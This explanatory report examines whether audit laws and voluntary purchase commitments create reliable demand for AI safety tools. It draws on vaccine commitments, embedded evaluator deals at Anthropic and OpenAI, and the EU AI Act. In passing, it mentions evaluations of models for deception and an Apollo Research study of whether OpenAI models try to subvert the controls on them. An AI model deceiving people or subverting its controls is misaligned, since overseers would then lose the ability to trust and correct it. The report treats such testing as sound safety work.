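# Legal audit requirements and voluntary purchase commitments as sources of demand for AI safety tools

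## What are the two sources of demand, and what would make demand reliable?

AI safety tools are products and services used to audit, test, evaluate or monitor AI systems for safety. For example, a tool might send thousands of hostile prompts to a chatbot before its release, or monitor a system in daily use for changes in its behaviour. Companies that build or use AI buy these tools, and so do the auditors they hire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit strictly, as an outside party using deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Some laws require much less, in some cases only a company's assessment of itself.

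A firm that wants to sell a safety tool has to pay for engineers and computing power years before it can earn any money, with no certainty that it will have customers in three years. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024), in *Assuring growth*, a briefing for the British think tank the Social Market Foundation, attribute this difficulty to uncertainty about future regulation and about which tools anyone will find useful, and to the risk of paying for research while demand is weak. They also repeat a forecast by an investor in the field that the market will grow from $1.6 billion in 2023 to $276 billion in 2030, but a forecast does not guarantee a start-up any income.

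Actual sales look more modest. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), counted 524 firms that supply "AI assurance" in Britain, but 225 of them were AI developers and only 84 were specialists. DSIT judged that demand was below its potential, partly because potential buyers did not understand the risks or the rules well. It found that most of those who did buy wanted to protect their reputations.

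The market is smaller still for frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose ones. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist non-profits and government institutes together had a few hundred full-time staff. Developers choose whether to take part in outside assessments, under confidential contracts that they negotiate one at a time. OpenAI, for instance, had no legal duty to arrange its outside tests of GPT-5, which covered deception, long-running autonomous work and offensive hacking, among other things. Philanthropists pay for much of the rest. A proposal in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, calls that support unpredictable and insufficient, and recommends that frontier companies pay into a shared assessment fund. For now, suppliers depend on income from a few developers and donors, any of whom can stop paying.

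### Why developers buy too little

Safety knowledge is close to what economists call a public good, because one company's use of it does not use it up and it is hard to keep others from benefiting. Suppose a new way of detecting deception in AI models costs $10 million to develop and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. The total benefit of $20 million exceeds the cost, but no developer would pay $10 million alone to gain $4 million.

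*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes this argument for frontier AI. Safety research has large upfront costs and its results spread easily to rivals, so exploratory work in particular is underfunded. Trout does not extend the claim to all safety work. Competition rewards companies for fixing frequent faults that annoy customers, such as chatbots that make up facts, so companies spend money on those. It rewards them much less for reducing the risk of a rare catastrophe. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism is a standard one. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority, but this is weaker support because it measures what researchers want rather than a shortfall in spending.

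The people who would suffer from an AI failure are often not the developer's customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fake intimate images, where the harm falls mostly on the victims rather than on the company whose system produced the images. A developer has even less reason to pay for preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Even paying customers may not get the safety they would be willing to pay for. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer chat. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains over the fee with each agency separately. The agencies then add their own safety training and compete. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears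 the loss. Better training by the provider therefore helps every agency, but the provider earns only the fees it can negotiate.

The size of the gap depends on the provider's bargaining power, φ, and how well its general safety data carry over to the agencies' own tasks, ρ, both measured between 0 and 1. In Tsoy's formulas, if the agencies pay a flat subscription fee and still do some training themselves, the provider invests a fraction φ^(1/(1 − ρ)) of the amount that would maximize the industry's joint profit. When φ and ρ are both one half, that fraction is a quarter. The agencies would gain by jointly paying for more investment, but they don't because each bargains alone.

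Tsoy's analysis is theoretical and covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risk. One of its results is also in the opposite direction, since competition generally pushes the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The shortage is mainly at the model provider, which is also the customer that a seller of frontier safety tools most needs.

### Two ways to create buyers

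An audit mandate is a legal duty to have a company or system assessed, either internally or by an outside body. An Illinois law, for example, will require the largest frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if it meets stated conditions. For example, a group of AI companies and donors might promise 20 million dollars for software that lets an auditor confirm how a developer trained a model without seeing the training data. When several funders jointly make such a promise for a product that does not yet exist, or that nobody yet makes at scale, it is called an advance market commitment. Donors used one for pneumococcal vaccines. A grant pays for the attempt to develop a product, so a company that receives a grant from the British government's 11-million-pound AI Assurance Innovation Fund can spend the money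 and still have no customer.

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways wanted Britain to use both mandatory standards on a three-year timetable and 50 million pounds for prizes, advance market commitments and other payments that depend on results. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, put more weight on ordinary commerce. They point out that uncertainty about risk keeps large companies from adopting AI, which gives sellers of AI a reason to pay for audits that reassure these customers. This incentive applies to risks the customer would bear but does little for outsiders, and Brundage and colleagues add that some frontier developers hardly sell to businesses at all. They see government purchasing as a middle way, in which ministries buy AI services only from developers that have passed an audit.

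### Buying an audit is different from buying a tool

When a law requires an audit, the money goes first to an auditor. Much of the fee pays for people's time, and the auditor decides whether to buy software, download free tools or write its own. In the British market, DSIT's study likewise separates advice, training and procedural help from technical tools for assessing AI systems.

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives sellers of audit tools some reason to worry. Of the 390 AI audit tools it catalogued up to September 2023, 77.9% were free and open-source. The true share is probably lower, because the catalogue includes only publicly listed tools. Nearly half of the catalogue consisted of statements of principle, checklists and similar aids, and only 8% of that group came with any code or data. The 35 practitioners interviewed for the paper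 often adapted existing tools or built their own. One journalist described writing custom data-collection software for almost every investigation, then struggling to keep it running.

The same interviews found many unmet needs, especially for access to companies' data and for consistent standards. These needs become demand only when someone has a budget for them, and a mandate that funds auditors' hours may not increase the budget for tools.

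Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways argue that compliance rules will attract investment in AI safety tools, much as emissions standards did for British climate technology. But they add that climate rules would not have driven nearly enough innovation if they had only required companies to report their emissions. By that reasoning, an audit that only checks whether a company has written a safety policy will create little demand for tools. Requiring auditors to establish whether a safeguard works will probably create more demand, including from developers who want to test themselves before the audit.

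### Five questions about reliability

In Tsoy's model, a compulsory minimum level of safety never lowers investment, and raises it whenever the minimum exceeds what the market would have supplied. This result assumes perfect enforcement. In practice, demand from an audit requirement or a purchase commitment can be lost at several points before the supplier is paid, so a supplier considering either one needs answers to five questions.

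1. How many buyers are there? With six customers, one merger removes a sixth of the market. A purchase commitment may have a single buyer, the pool of funders, and everything then hangs on that pool.

2. Do they really buy? A company can ignore a legal duty, or decide that the duty does not apply to it. Confusion has the same effect: in DSIT's survey only 44% of business leaders felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. Funders, for their part, can walk away from a pledge that is not a binding contract.

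3. Does the promise last? It has to outlive the development of the tool and then the years of sales that repay the cost. A legislature can postpone or repeal a mandate, and a company that made a generous pledge in a good year may regret it in a bad one.

4. Does the money reach tools? A purchase commitment names the product, so its money goes there directly. Under a mandate the tool-maker gets whatever share of the budget the auditor or the audited company chooses to spend on tools.

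5. Do buyers pay only for good tools? The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes the quality of assurance products and services as "currently unclear", and cites a World Privacy Forum report which suggests that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. Demand that pays for those as readily as for the rest is reliable for the seller and of little use to anyone else.

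### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a law requires six firms to buy a yearly audit, and a pool of funders promises $20 million for a tool that meets its specification.

| Question | Audit mandate | Purchase commitment |
|---|---|---|
| How many buyers, and how much money? | 6 firms at $3 million per audit | 1 pool of $20 million |
| Do they really buy? | 90% comply | 80% chance that the funders honour the promise (covers this row and the next) |
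| Does the promise last? | 70% chance that the law stands | (see above) |
| Does the money reach tools? | 25% of the fee | All of it |
| Do buyers pay only for good tools? | No term | 40% chance that any product qualifies |
| Expected spending on tools | About $2.8 million a year | $6.4 million, once |

The mandate's figure is 6 × 3 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.7, or about 2.8, and the commitment's is 20 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 6.4. Both figures are for the whole market, which rival suppliers would have to share.

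How soon total expected spending under the mandate exceeds the commitment depends on what the 70% means. If it is the chance that the law survives a single test and then stands for good, the total exceeds the commitment in the third year. If it is the chance that the law survives each year, starting with the first, expected yearly spending falls from 2.8 million to 2.0 million and then 1.4 million. The total then doesn't exceed the commitment until the fourth year, and it never passes about 9.5 million. The share of the fee spent on tools matters just as much. If that share were 5% instead of 25%, the total would take more than eleven years to match the commitment, even if the law faced only the single test.

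Averages also don't show how differently the two risks affect a small company. The commitment offers a 32% chance of 20 million dollars and otherwise nothing. Under the single-test reading, the mandate offers a 70% chance of about 4 million dollars a year. An investor with stakes in thirty start-ups might prefer the commitment in its early years, but a founder with eighteen months of cash probably would not.

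Total demand under the mandate does not depend on quality, because the law requires the six firms to buy audits whether the tools behind them are excellent or useless. Under the commitment, research that raises the chance of a qualifying product from 40% to 60% raises expected spending from $6.4 million to $9.6 million, so it is worth up to $3.2 million to suppliers. The same research would leave spending under the mandate at $2.8 million. A better tool could still win business from a worse one if auditors can tell them apart and want the better one. They may not want it when the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues warn can turn auditing into rubber-stamping. Under the commitment, the 40% is only the chance of meeting the funders' specification, and a tool can meet a badly written specification without making any AI system safer.

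## How does a purchase commitment work, and has anyone made one for AI safety tools?

In a purchase commitment, funders pledge a sum of money, or a price per unit, and write a specification for the product they want. When a supplier submits a product, a judge decides whether it qualifies. The funders pay on delivery, so a supplier whose product doesn't qualify earns nothing.

For the training-verification software in the previous section, the specification might require a tool to catch 95% of falsified training records in a blind test and to add no more than 2% to the cost of training. A university laboratory could run the test. If a tool passed, the funders would pay a fixed price for each developer that installed it.

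Economists call purchase commitments "pull" funding and research grants "push" funding. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) treats pull funding as a supplement to push funding. With pull funding, funders don't have to pick the winning project in advance, when researchers know much more than they do about its chances. But a small company needs someone else, usually an investor who believes in the pledge, to pay for development until the purchase.

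### Why the promise has to come before the work

A supplier usually has to develop its product before it can agree a price. By the time it bargains, it has already spent its development money, and the buyer knows this. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose a monitoring tool would cost $8 million to develop and $1 million to install, and would be worth $12 million to the one AI developer that needs it. Building it would create $3 million of net value. But once the supplier has spent the $8 million, it is better off accepting any price above $1 million than not selling, and the developer gains from any price below $12 million. If they split the difference, the price is $6.5 million and the supplier loses $2.5 million overall. A supplier that expects this won't build the tool. If the developer instead signed a contract for $10 million before work began, the supplier would make $1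 million and the developer would gain $2 million.

Hold-up is worse when there are few buyers, because the supplier can't sell its product elsewhere. Anyone who sells to frontier developers is in this position. Vaccine makers face a political form of hold-up, since governments and campaigners press for a lower price once the vaccine exists.

*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) presents the first formal model of how an advance market commitment (AMC) compensates a supplier that must invest before it bargains with a buyer. In the model, a donor bargains on behalf of a poor country with a vaccine supplier that can no longer recover its investment. A subsidy promised before the supplier invests makes up for what it expects to lose in the bargaining.

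The model also shows that a flat subsidy per dose can give a supplier little reason to build a larger factory. If a $100 million fund pays a single supplier $2 a dose, a factory that makes 10 million doses a year empties the fund in five years and one that makes 25 million empties it in two, but the supplier collects $100 million either way. Tying each supplier's share of the fund to the capacity it promises works better. Capacity would matter less for a software tool that developers can install themselves, since copying software costs almost nothing, but it would matter a good deal for a tool that needs the supplier's engineers on site.

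The right design also depends on how close the product is to existing. When a vaccine has nearly finished its trials, the funder knows that it works, and the main task is making enough of it. When the product is still far off, funders may end up paying for something that meets the specification but that nobody wants to use. Kremer and colleagues suggest a market test for this case, in which the countries that receive the vaccine pay part of the price. An AI fund could copy this by paying, say, 80% of a tool's price and leaving the AI developer that buys it to pay the other 20%. If developers refused the tool even at that price, the fund would have reason to doubt its specification.

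### What makes the pledge believable

Funders who pledge to pay later face the same temptation as in the bargaining that the pledge replaces. Once the tool exists, they would save money by paying less than they promised or by disqualifying it over a small fault. They may also have lost interest, or replaced the director who made the promise.

Suppliers and their investors discount the pledge accordingly. In the previous section's worked example, lowering the estimated chance that the funders honour their promise from 80% to 50% would cut expected spending from $6.4 million to $4 million. Outsiders may lower their estimate even if the funders' intentions haven't changed, because they can't verify those intentions.

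A binding contract helps because the supplier can sue if the buyer breaks it. Buyers of carbon removal, such as the Frontier group, use offtake contracts, which bind them to buy a supplier's future output. But a small start-up may not be able to afford a lawsuit against its biggest customer, so it is better protected if the funders put the money in an account and can't take it back. This is expensive for the funders, who may have to leave the money idle for ten years. A third party with good credit can solve that problem by guaranteeing the payments. None of this protects the supplier much if the funders also decide whether a product qualifies, since they save money each time they reject one.

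### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-documented advance market commitment (AMC) was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. That year, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. The World Bank promised to pass the money on to Gavi, the international body that buys vaccines for poor countries, even if a donor paid late or defaulted.

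Kremer and colleagues describe the terms. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year. A manufacturer that promised to supply a share of that for ten years secured the same share of the $1.5 billion, paid as a subsidy on its first sales. In return, it capped its price at $3.50 for every dose it sold under the programme. The offer covered 73 countries, which paid part of the price. A country could join only once it was reaching 70% of children with an older combined vaccine.

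In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the expected need, so each secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million. If a company sold all 300 million doses over ten years at the capped price, it would also earn $1.05 billion from ordinary sales, so the subsidy was less than a fifth of its potential revenue. Most of the money would come from Gavi and the countries themselves, which bought vaccines every year anyway. AI safety tools have no equivalent of Gavi, so an AMC for them would need either a regular buyer or a subsidy that covers a much larger share of revenue.

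Both companies expanded supply as Gavi issued further tenders, although demand from countries sometimes exceeded it. Pressure from purchasers and the public brought the price down to $2.90. In 2019, when $262 million of the fund was still uncommitted, a third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified with a vaccine reportedly priced at $2.

By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 countries, and suppliers were distributing more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. By 2018 nearly half the children in the eligible countries were getting the full course. Many of the others lived in India, which did not adopt the vaccine until 2017 and was using it in only five states by early 2020.

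### How much of this did the commitment cause?

Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives. The AMC should not get credit for all of them, because some of those children would have received a vaccine without any commitment. In 2007, a vaccine for the strains common in rich countries was already on sale, and vaccines for the strains in poor countries were in late-stage trials. The economists accept that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without the AMC, or at what price.

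To get a rough idea of the AMC's effect, they compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine, and shortages were less severe. They calculate that if the pneumococcal vaccine had spread only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

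This compares two vaccines, so any other difference between them, such as production problems at one factory, would distort the result. The authors considered six vaccine programmes and give sensible reasons for preferring rotavirus, including that three of the others involved old vaccines. But they also helped design the AMC they were evaluating. *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of signed outside reviews of the paper, recommends further work to check how robust the estimates are.

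Their fallback argument needs less data. At the programme's initial prices, vaccination saved a year of healthy life for about $83, so cheap that the AMC would have been worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped up vaccination. This is a persuasive defence of the spending, but it doesn't help predict how much a similar commitment would achieve elsewhere.

Some activists also objected that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that funders should focus on the lowest price a company would accept, which may be well above its production cost. They argue that paying too little is the worse mistake because children then go unvaccinated. By one of their calculations, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse $2, though that figure is sensitive to what else the money could have bought. They concede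 that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less.

The pilot is reasonable evidence that guaranteed money can get an almost finished product made and delivered in quantity. It is much weaker evidence that such money can create a new technology, because the vaccines were already in late trials. Among AI safety tools, software that sends hostile prompts to chatbots is at roughly the same stage as those vaccines were, since companies already sell it. A way to verify a training run without seeing the data is further from ready, closer to the malaria vaccine that Kremer and the economist Rachel Glennerster had in mind when they proposed AMCs in 2004.

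Politics may push funders towards the nearer targets. A company with a product almost ready has more reason to lobby than one with an early idea, and politicians get little credit for a commitment that pays out after they leave office. Kremer and colleagues also expect companies to lobby for a specification that fits their own approach and excludes their rivals'. Funders of a vaccine could at least name the strains it had to cover, but experts still disagree about what a good test for deception in an AI model would measure, which leaves more room for lobbying over the specification.

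### Funds and grants for AI evaluation

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways called for advance market commitments for AI assurance in 2024. Since then, AI companies and donors have mostly offered money for research and evaluators' time, and access to models. None of the arrangements described below requires anyone to buy a tool because it meets a published specification.

A proposal published by Tech Policy Press in July 2025 comes close to a purchase commitment in one respect, because it would pool several buyers' money. Leading companies would each pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million per company by the proposal's estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund and would choose and pay the assessors, so that no assessor depended on the company it was examining. It would also rotate assessors who worked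 with a single company.

The proposal would bind nobody until companies signed up to it, and it has no minimum term. Because contributions would be set as a share of capital spending, a company that halved that spending after a bad year would also halve its payment, possibly just when it was cutting its own safety staff. Like an audit mandate, the fund would buy assessments rather than tools.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, already has an AI Safety Fund, which combines company and philanthropic money. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran it independently at first. The fund makes grants, so it is push funding. It owes a grantee the money for an approved project until the project ends, but its contributors can decline to refill the fund.

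Anthropic took a similar approach in 2024, when it offered to fund outside groups to develop tests of advanced AI models. Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* reported that the company was willing to pay for benchmarks of advanced capabilities. The Stack noted that it was unclear how Anthropic would share the results with the rest of the industry. Such an offer lets a company choose whom to pay and stop when it likes, but Anthropic's was still useful to small evaluation groups because a grant arrives before the work is finished.

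The largest sum dates from September 2026, when Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that the two companies each "expect to invest" at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, at least four times what the AI Assessment Fund would ask of the biggest spender.

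But the word "expect" gives no supplier a right to the money, and either company can revise its expectations next year. The money is for "building capacity", which might mean software but could equally mean hiring consultants. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic argues that the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, and says it is paying because neither exists yet. There are also no agreed standards for what evaluators inside a company may see or must report, so a supplier that wanted to build tools for them would have little to base a design on.

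### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Earlier that September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay committing the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work on those terms. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

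Anthropic can, however, remove confidential information from METR's reports. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it shared its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers advance faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

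The word "ongoing" suggests steady demand but specifies no date. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objected in September that Anthropic could revoke, at its discretion, any authority METR has over it. Gyges was writing before the October terms came out, and about whether METR can restrain Anthropic, but the point also applies to suppliers. Someone building software for METR's team would be relying on a policy that Amodei announced in an essay, and that he or a successor could reverse in another. Reversing it would damage Anthropic's reputation, and the damage may be large while the subject is in the news.

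OpenAI's agreements are shorter. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI to investigate whether its models try to subvert the controls on them.

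*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes in unusual detail the terms of a six-week pilot by Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for further access and may request redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. If OpenAI loses interest, it can simply let the pilot expire.

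Transluce is also taking no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Working unpaid protects Transluce's independence, but it means one of the most prominent evaluation agreements of 2026 brings the evaluator no revenue. Transluce may use some of its own tools during the pilot and could learn a lot about what a developer needs, but a commercial start-up would also need revenue to pay its engineers.

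Goodfire's role looks more like a sale. The company studies the internal workings of AI models and will use its software platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI's researchers will be the main readers of its findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this resembles contract work. If so, this arrangement is the closest here to ordinary demand for a safety tool, and it arose because the tool is useful to the developer. That fits Trout's argument that companies readily pay for safety work that also improves their products.

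The OpenAI agreements also show how a company can deliver less than a loosely worded promise suggested. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic by giving outside evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks the agreements were worth having and might lead to something better, given that nobody was forcing OpenAI to make them.

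### How AI companies have kept earlier promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments, which carried no penalties for breaking them, covered outside testing, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and rewards for people who report faults.

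*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average score for the security of model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero in that area.

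These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. Some of the companies also do little model development, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them. A high score doesn't prove that the pledge changed anything either, since a company may already have been doing the same things. Wang and colleagues therefore can't say how many promises the companies broke, but they do show that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept a promise.

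That makes a pledge a weak basis for a supplier deciding whether to build something. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%, so a pledge from a leading developer may deserve more trust than one from a smaller firm. But a score of 60% on a checklist of public documents gives a supplier much less assurance than a contract would.

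Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state exactly what a company must do and what evidence would show that it has done it, suit the company's business, and be verifiable by outsiders. A well-designed purchase commitment meets most of these recommendations because the funders can't pay until a judge has compared a product with a specification.

The next White House agreement, which leading AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, was also voluntary. Its safety standards include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The companies pledged to partner with outside auditors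 or evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling that pledge, and Mowshowitz thinks this is plausibly true, even though one of them is an unpaid six-week pilot.

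## What do AI laws now oblige anyone to buy?

Most AI laws that require an assessment let the company do it itself. The EU's AI Act requires an outside assessor for some biometric systems and for some AI built into products such as machines and medical devices. An Illinois law will require an outside auditor for the largest frontier developers from 2028. A company can meet nearly every other duty in these laws with its own staff and software.

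### The EU AI Act: self-assessment for most high-risk uses

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for systems that it classes as high-risk. In this assessment, the provider must show before the sale that the system meets legal requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy, among other things. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. Under "internal control" the provider carries out the assessment alone. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, an organisation that an EU country has designated to do this work.

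Article 43 of the Act determines which procedure applies. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps the procedures for each kind of system from the legal texts. All four authors work at the German Accreditation Body, which checks whether outside assessors are competent. The body stands to gain from more outside assessment, but the paper gives the authors' own views, and anyone can check the mapping against the law.

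Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. In seven of them, the provider must use internal control, which means it assesses its own compliance. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own technical documentation and quality management system (its written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the software), then declares that the product complies. A certificate from an outside assessor might reassure customers, but it is not part of the legal procedure.

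The company will need evidence that its software is accurate and robust, so a seller of testing tools could win some business. But the seller will compete with the company's own engineers and with free tools.

Jacobs and colleagues point out that internal control also involves only one check of the quality management system, whereas a notified body has to keep checking. The provider must repeat the assessment only if it substantially modifies the system. The duty to monitor a product after its sale is more promising for toolmakers, because it lasts as long as customers use the product and could support a subscription. But here too, the provider may write the software itself.

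Some providers can avoid even the self-assessment. A system on the Annex III list doesn't count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes the initial judgement, and must document it and register the system. The number of companies with assessment duties will therefore depend partly on how leniently providers judge their own systems.

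### Biometric systems: finished standards reduce outside demand

The eighth area in Annex III is biometrics, which includes remote face recognition. Here the provider must hire a notified body unless it has fully applied harmonised standards, the European technical standards that the Commission requests and then cites in the EU's Official Journal. "Common specifications", which the Commission can adopt itself, have the same effect. A provider that has fully applied either may choose internal control instead. (Separate rules cover systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities.)

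Progress on standards can therefore shrink the market for outside assessment. Suppose 200 companies sell biometric systems and there are no standards yet. All 200 need a notified body. If standards then appear and 150 of the companies apply them in full, only 50 still have to hire one. Some of the 150 may do so anyway to impress customers.

The standards were still pending when Jacobs and colleagues wrote, which is partly why the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. If the standards are ready when the rules take effect, compulsory demand for biometric assessments may be small from the start.

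Where a notified body is involved, it assesses the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, then keeps the quality management system under surveillance, which includes further tests of the AI system. Jacobs and colleagues consider this procedure largely suitable for AI. They argue that a single inspection can't establish much about a system that keeps learning or whose workings are opaque, so an assessor also has to look at how the company deals with unexpected behaviour over time. Suppliers would get repeat business from this, but only from providers who can't use internal control or choose not to.

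### AI inside regulated products

AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, goes through the assessment procedure in that product's own law. These products include machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Vehicles belong to a separate group that is not yet subject to any AI Act assessment.

The AI counts as high-risk only if the product law requires a third-party assessment of the product. A machine whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning always needs one. Manufacturers of some other machinery, and of toys, can avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards.

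It was unclear whether AI in those products was high-risk at all because, read strictly, the law doesn't "require" an outside assessment that the manufacturer can avoid. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the AI is high-risk. Article 43 lets such manufacturers skip the notified body only if they also apply harmonised standards covering the AI Act's requirements, and that condition would be pointless if the AI weren't high-risk.

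The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, is compatible with their view. According to its preamble, a product containing high-risk AI does not automatically need a notified body, and manufacturers keep any right they had to rely on harmonised standards. Manufacturers must still do the compliance work, but they don't automatically have to pay an outsider to check it.

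Jacobs and colleagues found a more serious gap in medical devices. Custom-made software that guides decisions about a patient's diagnosis or treatment can fall into the highest risk class of medical device law. But that law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, so the AI Act doesn't classify the AI in them as high-risk, and none of its high-risk requirements apply. The researchers want this gap fixed urgently and think legislators probably didn't intend it.

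Product law also determines what kind of assessment the manufacturer buys. Under some procedures, a notified body examines the design or a specimen of the product but does not audit the company's quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that such an examination would detect an AI system that becomes more biased as it learns from its users. They also saw a risk that, under the Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus, an assessor could audit the company's procedures for some products without testing the AI. The European Union describes its final change to this part of Article 43 as a technical correction that aligns the assessment with providers' other duties.

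The procedures that include testing the AI are more promising for suppliers. Existing assessors have an advantage in this work because notified bodies that already assess medical devices or machinery may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in those products without a separate designation for 18 months from July 27, 2026.

The amendment also requires some providers to pay for an assessment without choosing the assessor. The Commission's AI Office is now responsible for compulsory outside assessments of high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of those that belong to a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission passes the work to a notified body, which the provider pays directly. This prevents providers from shopping around for a lenient assessor. However, the rule on companies' own models excludes AI in regulated products, so in practice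 it will mainly cover biometric systems.

### The EU code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. It doesn't require an outsider to do the testing.

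The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models, in addition to running their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the code's full risk assessment. It can also skip it if it looked early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an adequate search.

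The second exception could matter a good deal, because specialist evaluators are scarce and the developer may go ahead without them if they are all busy. The exception becomes harder to use as more evaluators enter the market, so a larger supply could increase demand.

Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signing gives a developer a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act, and a developer that doesn't follow the code has to persuade the Commission by other means. The fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, are for breaking the Act itself. A developer could therefore decline outside evaluation and still comply with the law. Even a signatory may not have to pay evaluators, because an unpaid arrangement like Transluce's pilot at OpenAI might be enough.

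### California and New York require disclosure

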